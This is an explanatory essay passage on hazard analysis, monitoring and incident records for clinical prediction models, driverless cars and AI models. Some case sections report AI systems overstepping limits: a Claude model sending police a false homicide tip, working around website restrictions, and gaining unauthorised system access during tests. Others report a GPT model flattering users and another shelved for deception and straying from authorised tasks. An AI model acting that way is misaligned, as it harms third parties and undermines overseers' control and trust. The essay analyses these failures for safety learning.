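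Karen Boyd examined whether such documents work in a 2021 paper, which *Right the docs* (2023) lists among its references. According to its title, datasheets help machine-learning engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. Noticing is the outcome that matters most for a document of this kind, but it is still an early link in the chain. An engineer who reads about the missing cancer patients must then persuade someone to pay for more records, and a datasheet can't do that. It also helps only if the person who wrote it knew what was missing and thought it worth mentioning. (How often developers publish complete documents is a separate question.)

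### Support for each action

The strength of the evidence depends on which outcome the hospital wants to improve. If it wants to find more bugs, it has good reason to give testers a list of capabilities, although the supporting experiment had only 18 people. If it wants nurses to make better decisions, a specific warning is worth trying where nurses alone outperform the model, but the direct evidence that such warnings work better than unexplained AI answers comes mainly from results on one pair of woodpeckers. Strict instructions have the largest measured effect on the behaviour of AI agents, but this was measured on tasks in a test environment.

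None of these experiments measured failures in ordinary use, such as staff treating septic patients too late. The hospital could measure these failures by initially showing its new chemotherapy warning for a randomly chosen half of chemotherapy patients. Suppose staff currently recognise sepsis late in 40 per cent of the chemotherapy patients who develop it, and the warning would reduce this to 20 per cent. The hospital would need about 80 septic patients in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A single ward might take years to see that many, so several hospitals would have to take part and agree beforehand on when to stop the trial if the warning was clearly helping.

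## Monitoring and the records of deployed systems

Once the sepsis model is in daily use, the hospital has to find out whether the hazards in its log are occurring. To support this monitoring, each log entry needs an observable signal, a threshold for action, an owner and an agreed response. A signal with no owner has the same weakness as the hiking assistant's dashboard, which nobody was assigned to check. The hospital might start with these four entries (all figures are invented).

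| Hazard | Signal | Threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine values arrive in the wrong unit | Daily median creatinine | Below 70 or above 100 micromoles per litre | Interface engineer | Compare with the laboratory's own records. If they disagree, stop the alerts and examine all patients on a schedule |
| The ward takes in more chemotherapy patients | Weekly number of such patients | 23 or more | Data team | Retest the model on recent chemotherapy patients and examine them every two hours meanwhile |
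| The model misses more sepsis | Monthly number of septic patients with no alert | 8 out of 20 | Senior doctor | Review each case, and restore the previous version if an update is to blame |
| Nurses stop responding | Weekly share of alerts with an examination within 30 minutes | Below 80% | Ward manager | Ask nurses which alerts they skip, and adjust the model |

The unit switch is easy to spot because a median that is normally 85 would fall to about 1 within a day. The median can also reveal a fault that a check on single values would miss, such as a laboratory machine that reads everything 30 per cent too high.

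A change in the mix of patients is harder to tell from chance. Suppose the ward treats 400 patients a week, of whom an average of 12 are on chemotherapy. By chance alone, that number will reach 19 about twice a year, but it will reach 23 less than once in five years. If the true average doubles to 24, a warning threshold of 19 will detect the change in the first week about 88 per cent of the time, and a threshold of 23 about 62 per cent. The higher threshold may delay detection by a week or two, but the data team is more likely to take its warnings seriously.

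Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, call this change in the inputs covariate shift. They distinguish it from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The heart drug that hides a racing pulse causes concept drift. Few patients take it, so the ward's average pulse barely moves, and the hospital can notice the problem only by checking who developed sepsis.

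That information comes late, because laboratory cultures can take days and a doctor may have to read the whole chart. It is also sparse. Suppose 20 patients a month develop sepsis and the model's miss rate doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. There is only a 58 per cent chance that the number of misses will reach the threshold of 8 in the first month, and by the end of that month about four extra patients will have had no alert. The hospital therefore needs to monitor inputs to detect problems quickly, and also outcomes, because some faults don't show up in the inputs.

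### When treatment hides the answer

Even a complete record of outcomes can mislead. If a nurse responds to an alert, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that a model can look worse the more harm it prevents.

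Suppose the model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 40 of those 100 would develop sepsis, as would 10 of the other 900. Early treatment prevents 20 of the 40 cases.

| | Without the effect of treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Septic patients with an alert | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

A data team that trusted the records might abandon a useful model. Or it might retrain the model on those records, which would teach it not to give a warning for the 20 patients it had helped.

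Ansari and colleagues discuss several remedies. The hospital could withhold alerts for a few patients at random, which gives an honest measurement but may put those patients at risk. It could track deaths or other results instead, but these also change with the seasons and with other treatments. Their own solution is to estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back:

true share of correct alerts = recorded share + cases prevented / alerts

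In the example, this gives 0.20 + 20/100 = 0.40. The correction worked well in simulations, but it depends on a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. So far it also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, while the sepsis model makes a new one every hour.

A model can also be harmful when its predictions are accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy only to patients with the longest predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients it would help most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its predictions still look accurate. The hospital should therefore monitor what happens to patients, such as the time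 from the first signs of sepsis to antibiotics, as well as the model's accuracy.

### The cost of false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of septic patients for whom the model raises an alert, and specificity is the share of other patients for whom it stays silent. Suppose sensitivity is 90 per cent, specificity is 95 per cent, and 1 per cent of patients have sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, 100 have sepsis and 90 of them get an alert. Of the other 9,900, 5 per cent also get one, which makes 495 false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is:

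90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

| Per 10,000 patients | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 5% of patients have sepsis | 450 | 475 | 49% |

Catching every case barely changes the result, because nearly all the false alarms come from the large number of healthy patients. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, the starting figures give 65 minutes of work for every septic patient the model finds.

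When five out of six sepsis alerts are false, nurses may reasonably start to ignore them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns of this "alert fatigue" when hospitals set the threshold for pop-up alerts too low. Suppose the software correctly flags 90 of 100 septic patients, but nurses ignore 40 per cent of alerts at random. They then act on only 54 of the 90 correct alerts. A stricter threshold might lower sensitivity to 75 per cent and raise specificity to 99 per cent, which would give 75 correct alerts and 99 false ones. If nurses responded to 95 per cent of these, they would reach 71 septic patients. The stricter threshold would then help nurses reach more septic patients, even though the lower one would do better in a test of the software alone.

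### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic patient records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12 per cent of these were correct, and it missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It flagged 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated in time.

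The test also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen septic patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the team considered imprecise.

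Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They suggest that the original may have done badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so this is the lactate problem from the hospital's FMEA, occurring in a real product.

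| Range across the four health systems | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Correct alerts, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

The second version did better at every site. The comparison may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the second version's alerts were live while the original ran silently. Doctors who see an alert may order more cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis requires both, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch.

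The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could catch far more or far fewer cases than it intended. Epic also advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30 per cent of septic patients met the definition of sepsis during that period, and the researchers excluded them. Catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching about 42 per cent of all septic patients there.

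False alarms remain common. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this could make the model perform worse. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays near Boston and used the second version without local tuning. The model's AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score. When they counted every prediction, as staff would experience it, the AUC was 0.62 and only 4 per cent of alerts were correct. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered, which is much like the muted-alert hazard that STPA revealed on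 the invented ward.

After the failure of Epic's model was publicly documented, Epic released a measurably better version, although the timing does not prove that the criticism caused the improvement. Neither study measured whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic said that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

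### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Regulators' records cover many more products in less detail. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation.

| Clinical study of the device's performance | Devices | Recalled |
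|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but they also differed in other ways. For example, makers recalled 12.1 per cent of products that combine software with hardware and only 2.1 per cent of standalone software. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7 per cent for a typical device with a study, 4.9 per cent without one and 5.4 per cent where the information is missing. These estimates are very uncertain. The relative risk for missing information was 1.39, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no effect.

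*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link between recalls and a lack of reported validation. Of the 950 devices studied, 60 were involved in 182 recalls. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that took the same regulatory route.

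Both results could be explained by makers finding problems before release when they test on patients, or by careful makers doing many things well, of which a clinical study is the most visible. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push for faster launches. Large companies may also have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to arrange a recall. Recall counts depend on whether someone finds a failure and acts on it, as well as on how often devices fail.

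Reports of individual problems are even harder to interpret. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports to the AI devices they studied, and more than 98 per cent came from fewer than five devices. They caution that the makers of those devices may simply be diligent about reporting. Every report omitted the location of the event, and 73 per cent omitted whether a health professional had filed it. Two reports concerned deaths, and both stated that the device was not responsible. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, gives a newer count of 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025, of which only 115 mention software, algorithms or programming.

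The reports also do not include how often people used each device. Suppose one maker's product fails 10 times in 1,000 uses and the maker reports 80 per cent of the failures, while a rival's product fails 20 times in 1,000 uses and the rival reports 20 per cent. The public record would show 8 failures for the first product and 4 for the second, even though the second fails twice as often.

An absence of reports about a device is equally uninformative. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching entry in either of the databases of problem reports and safety notices. Known limits are especially likely to go unrecorded, because the reporting rules mainly concern malfunctions, injuries and deaths. If a device estimates an 80 per cent chance that a patient has a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned. An error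 in its estimates becomes visible only across many patients, for example if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, and no individual report would contain that figure.

These records also contain little information about hazard analysis. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's public summaries reported safety risks for only 6.1 per cent of devices. A maker may have done a thorough analysis that the summary leaves out, so researchers cannot use the summaries to tell which devices had one.

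### Driverless cars

Crash records for driverless cars are much better, because companies must report even minor crashes and researchers know how far the cars have driven. Distance matters a great deal because total crashes depend partly on how much the cars drive. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

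Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes by June 2026. In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

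The two sources differ on where the cars do best. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's results by city.

| City | Institute: fewer crashes | Waymo: fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 65% |
| San Francisco | 35% | 90% |

Much of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco comes from its high estimate of the crash rate for human drivers there. Waymo puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, while its own rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.56). It weights the human rate by area and adjusts it for unreported crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends heavily on them. The overall conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is better supported than the percentage for any single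 city.

The records also show which failures remain. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. By the company's figures, rear-end crashes, including those in which another driver hit the Waymo car, now make up about half of its injury crashes. These figures are useful for a hazard log, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from hazard analysis, because the cars also have better sensors than people and never drive drunk or tired.

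### Do failures repeat?

If most AI failures are of known kinds, developers could prevent many of them by studying earlier failures. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, held 1,366 incidents by March 2026. The database's editors classify repeats as "incident variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as events with causes and harms similar to those of an earlier incident.

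Incident databases are a poor basis for measuring how often a given failure happens. The three compared in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) all depend on news coverage and define incidents differently. Journalists may lose interest in repeated cases of the same fault, so these are probably underrepresented. News stories also rarely explain the technical cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers hold the detailed records, which outsiders usually cannot see. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a database for AI agents in which every entry must describe how the failure happened, since several general databases have no explicit field for this.

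*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It sorts 150 incidents from systems with several AI components into 23 failure modes. The faults include endless retries and, as in the similar creatinine problem, data of the wrong type passing between components. These are ordinary engineering failures that a team could have listed in advance.

The sorting does not prove that new failures repeat old ones, however, because the researchers derived the 23 modes from the same 150 incidents. A fairer test would derive the modes from the older incidents and count how many of the newer ones fit. The collection also includes only incidents with a documented root cause, so it over-represents faults that engineers can explain and organisations that investigate them.

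A high rate of repeated failures could mean that later developers had not heard of the earlier failures, or that theyknew and did nothing. Better sharing of incident records, such as through another database, would help only in the first case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still "nascent", and incident databases do not generally record what developers knew beforehand.

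### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Regulators could learn more from the next set of recalls by asking each maker for its hazard log as it stood before release. The logs would show whether each maker missed the fault or identified it but had no working safeguard against it. Regulators could then see which failure is more common, but not how many failures hazard analysis prevents, because prevented failures don't lead to recalls.

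Measuring the benefit of hazard analysis requires similar organisations that differ only in whether they do it. Researchers could take hospitals that are about to install the same sepsis model and randomly assign half to carry out a hazard analysis, act on it and monitor the results. The other half would install the model in the usual way and get the same number of extra staff hours for general quality work, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra hours.

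The researchers could not rely on incident reports, since nurses who have just taken part in a hazard analysis would probably report more. Instead, doctors who did not know which group each hospital was in would review a random sample of charts for late treatment of sepsis. Suppose late treatment affects 30 per cent of septic patients, and the analysis reduces this to 24 per cent. With 50 septic patients from each hospital, and a modest allowance for patients in the same hospital being similar, the trial would need about 34 hospitals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is a large trial, but 731 hospitals were already using the second version of Epic's model in August 2025, and many hospitals using the original will presumably switch.

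## Case reports of failures foreseen and missed

Incident databases and recall counts rarely show what developers knew before a failure. Accident investigators can sometimes find out, because they read internal documents and interview staff. Companies also publish accounts of their own mistakes. These reports cover only a few cases, but they can show at what point awareness of a hazard failed to protect people.

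| Where awareness broke down | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| Nobody listed the hazard | Nobody thinks of the new heart drug that hides a racing pulse |
| Somebody knew of it, but it had no test or safeguard | A doctor mentions chemotherapy patients at a meeting, and nobody tests the model on them |
| A safeguard failed, or nobody watched it | An engineer switches off the creatinine check during an upgrade and forgets to switch it back on |
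| The team found the problem in time | A new version does badly on kidney patients, and the hospital keeps the old one |

Missed hazards and foreseen hazards need different remedies. A better method of analysis might identify the heart drug hazard, but it would not help a hospital that had already listed the unit switch as a hazard and then lost its check for it. This classification applies to hazards rather than accidents because one accident can involve several hazards.

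### A hazard nobody listed

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real, unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for tips, and the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic made the case public in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites.

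Anthropic's staff had thought about what could go wrong and had forbidden the model to buy anything, log in to a site, open an account, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", in the company's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A false tip is arguably destructive, because it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, but the model would have had to work that out for itself. The danger of a form is harder to recognise on the screen than most of the forbidden actions, because it depends on who reads the form and what they do next.

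Anthropic has not published a hazard log for the test, so somebody may have raised the problem and been overruled. The instructions are the best available evidence that nobody raised it.

The tip did no known harm, partly because the website's spam filter caught it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The filter had nothing to do with Anthropic, and its makers had probably never considered this hazard.

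Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company says its new tooling blocked every case it had described (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement, because the engineers presumably had them in mind when they built the tooling. A stronger test would use harmful actions the engineers had not seen.

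### A known risk without a test

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account, says that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

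Such a test need not have been large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model gave flattering answers to 5 per cent of requests for feedback and the new one to 15 per cent. On 200 such requests, testers would expect about 10 flattering answers from the old model and 30 from the new one, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance.

The tests that OpenAI did run looked good. One of them gave the update to a small number of users and measured their reactions, including how often they clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. But the update had also introduced those clicks as a reward signal in training, so both the training and the test relied partly on user approval. That made user approval a common cause of failure, like the thermometer that misleads both the nurse and the sepsis model. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the training and the test will favor it.

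The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Reviewers who assessed each change separately could easily have missed this effect.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

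The account is unusually informative about what staff knew, but the company wrote it, and no outside investigator established who had raised the risk or how strongly.

### Safeguards that failed or went unwatched

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

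The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle for a while. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated her as standing still, or as travelling along the next lane, when she was walking steadily into the car's path.

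Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly braking could increase. Within those limits, the car, travelling at 44 miles per hour, needed about 40 metres to stop, so it had to start braking slightly more than two seconds before impact. At that moment the software still classified Herzberg as a cyclist in the neighbouring lane. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

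The software then paused for one second. Uber had programmed this delay before any emergency braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, which is the hazard from the HARA example. The car travelled another 19 metres during the pause, and the operator got no alert when it began. After the pause, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car slowed gently and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact.

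All this left the operator as the main safeguard. She was looking down towards her phone, which had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer in the driver's seat could see a colleague at the edge of the road from 194 metres away.

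Uber had partly anticipated that operators might become inattentive. It banned phones, put a camera in each car and had managers spot-check the video, but it could not document how often they did so. The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, enough to learn that the trip was usually uneventful. The company had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

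The car, a Volvo, had another possible safeguard in its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for switching it off, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber solved these problems and made Volvo's system available during self-driving.

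| Hazard | What Uber had in place | Where awareness broke down |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes hard for no reason | A one-second pause | Nowhere obvious, but the pause made real emergencies more dangerous |
| The car needs to brake in an emergency | The operator, with Volvo's brakes switched off | The safeguard failed |
| The operator stops watching the road | A phone ban, a camera and spot-checks | Nobody watched the safeguard closely enough |
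| Somebody crosses away from a crosswalk | Limited ability to predict the person's path | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the evidence conflicts. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes NTSB investigators, who wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". That suggests nobody had listed the hazard. But according to the final report, the software could predict such a crossing if it consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber's engineers may therefore have considered jaywalkers but handled them badly.

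Anthropic's police tip was in the company's logs from the first night, but the company took 72 days to notice it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police 9 days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A rule requiring companies to report incidents immediately would have saved at most those 9 days. Most of the delay occurred because nobody had yet searched the logs for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic had begun reviewing its records in July, but it started with cybersecurity tests, where it expected the most serious problems.

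Even a deliberate search for failures can miss some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The tests were meant to run without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records and found three cases. It discovered the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering records for an outside evaluator. OpenAI was also slow to recognise its part in a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

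Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. The new scan found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four successes are not many. If a scan catches each case independently with probability r, it catches all four with probability:

P(all four found) = r^4

A scan with a 47 per cent chance of catching each serious case would find all four about 5 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the result does not rule out a scan that misses half of all serious cases. Anthropic also knew about the four cases when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find.

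### Stopped before release

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, had told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of company standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Reuters, citing the Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

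In this case, somebody had identified the hazards, the company had tests for them, and managers acted on the results at a commercial cost. In its account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had promised to treat problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a release, even when users liked the model. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that promise, but other pressures could also explain it. OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models that same month, and a bad release would have been especially embarrassing.

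Because OpenAI did not release the model, no one can be sure whether it would have caused serious harm or whether the tests raised a false alarm about a model no worse than its predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's comparison. This is consistent with a successful repair, but the comparison did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, so it does not show whether the rate fell between the two models.

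### A case the record does not settle

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped, then drove forward to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent identified three errors (Carrier Management, 2024). The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

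Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible because a car that stays in its lane blocks traffic and emergency crews, a problem San Francisco's fire department knew well. But pulling over is very dangerous when a person is under the car. Perhaps nobody at Cruise had listed that hazard. Engineers may instead have listed it and relied on the emergency stop, which failed because the car misread the collision. Or they may have known that the car was poor at detecting people so close to it and put off fixing this.

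All these explanations fit the accident, and the published investigation does not show which is correct. The lawyers focused on who knew what after the accident and what they told regulators. Exponent's analysis is partly redacted, and Cruise's safety engineering practices were outside the scope of both parts of the investigation. A hazard log from before the accident would probably settle the question, but no such log is public.

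California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason, the department stated, was that Cruise had failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Cruise acknowledged this reason when it released the findings. The company lost many of its leaders and cut 24 per cent of its staff. Whatever Cruise's engineers had known beforehand, the regulator that could take the cars off the road did not learn of the failure promptly.

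### Hindsight

After an accident, investigators know which warning mattered, but the people working before it had to pick that warning out from many others. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was.

The unease of OpenAI's testers is a good example. Suppose that 1 update in 10 has a serious problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the bad updates. If they also feel uneasy about 40 per cent of the good ones, the chance that an update is bad, given their unease, is:

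(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

Releasing the update would then be risky, but not absurd. If testers feel uneasy about only 5 per cent of good updates, the figure rises to 64 per cent, and ignoring their unease looks reckless. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o, but it does not report how testers felt about them. To learn how well testers' doubts predict bad updates, a company has to record those doubts for every release, including the ones that go well.

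Long hazard lists create a similar trap. Suppose the hospital lists 165 scenarios, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least one happens is:

1 − 0.99^165 ≈ 81%

An investigator who then opens the log will find the event described in advance and may conclude that the hospital ignored a clear warning, even though the other 164 entries looked just as clear. It would be fairer to ask how the hospital ranked the scenario at the time and whether it had good reason to work on others first. This defence is fairly weak in Uber's case, because an inattentive operator was an obvious danger in a system that depended on the operator for emergency braking.

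Hindsight can also make a method of analysis look more effective than it is. One example is the judgement from Google's STPA trial, which Falzone and Thomas described in 2021, that the two engineers' findings would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. But finding a defect prevents an incident only if someone acts on it and the repair works. If, to use invented percentages, Google had acted on half of the defects and 80 per cent of the repairs had worked, the expected number of incidents prevented would be 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. That could still be an excellent result for five months of part-time work.

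The engineers' judgement would be more convincing if they had made it in advance. A company could have a team analyse a service, seal the list of defects for a year without acting on it, and then compare it with the year's incidents. The list would have to exclude any defect dangerous enough to need immediate repair. The company would also learn how many of the listed defects never led to an incident, which a retrospective review tends to leave out.

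### Reports follow failures

The NTSB investigated Uber because one of the company's test cars killed someone. Its report cannot establish how common Uber's weaknesses were at companies whose test cars had killed nobody, because the NTSB did not investigate them.

Suppose 100 companies test driverless cars, and 80 of them have no safety division. Serious accidents happen at 8 of those 80 companies and at 2 of the 20 with a safety division, so the accident rate is 10 per cent in both groups. An analyst who reads only the ten accident reports will see that 8 of the 10 companies lacked a safety division, which makes the lack of one look like a cause of the accidents.

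The NTSB's investigators traced the Uber crash second by second, from the discarded tracking history to the operator's phone, and showed how better safeguards could have interrupted it. Their case against Uber does not depend on a count of this kind. An accident report can be strong evidence about how one failure happened without revealing much about how often similar weaknesses lead to harm.

Successful prevention is harder to see. If a hazard analysis prevents nine accidents and misses a tenth, the public record will probably contain only a report of the tenth. When a hospital quietly corrects a unit conversion before installing its software, newspapers don't report it. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception because people were expecting the model and its cancellation made news.

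Companies' disclosures depend on how hard they look for failures and what they choose to publish. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents, the number of records reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Readers therefore cannot calculate a rate from it, or compare Anthropic with a company that has published nothing.

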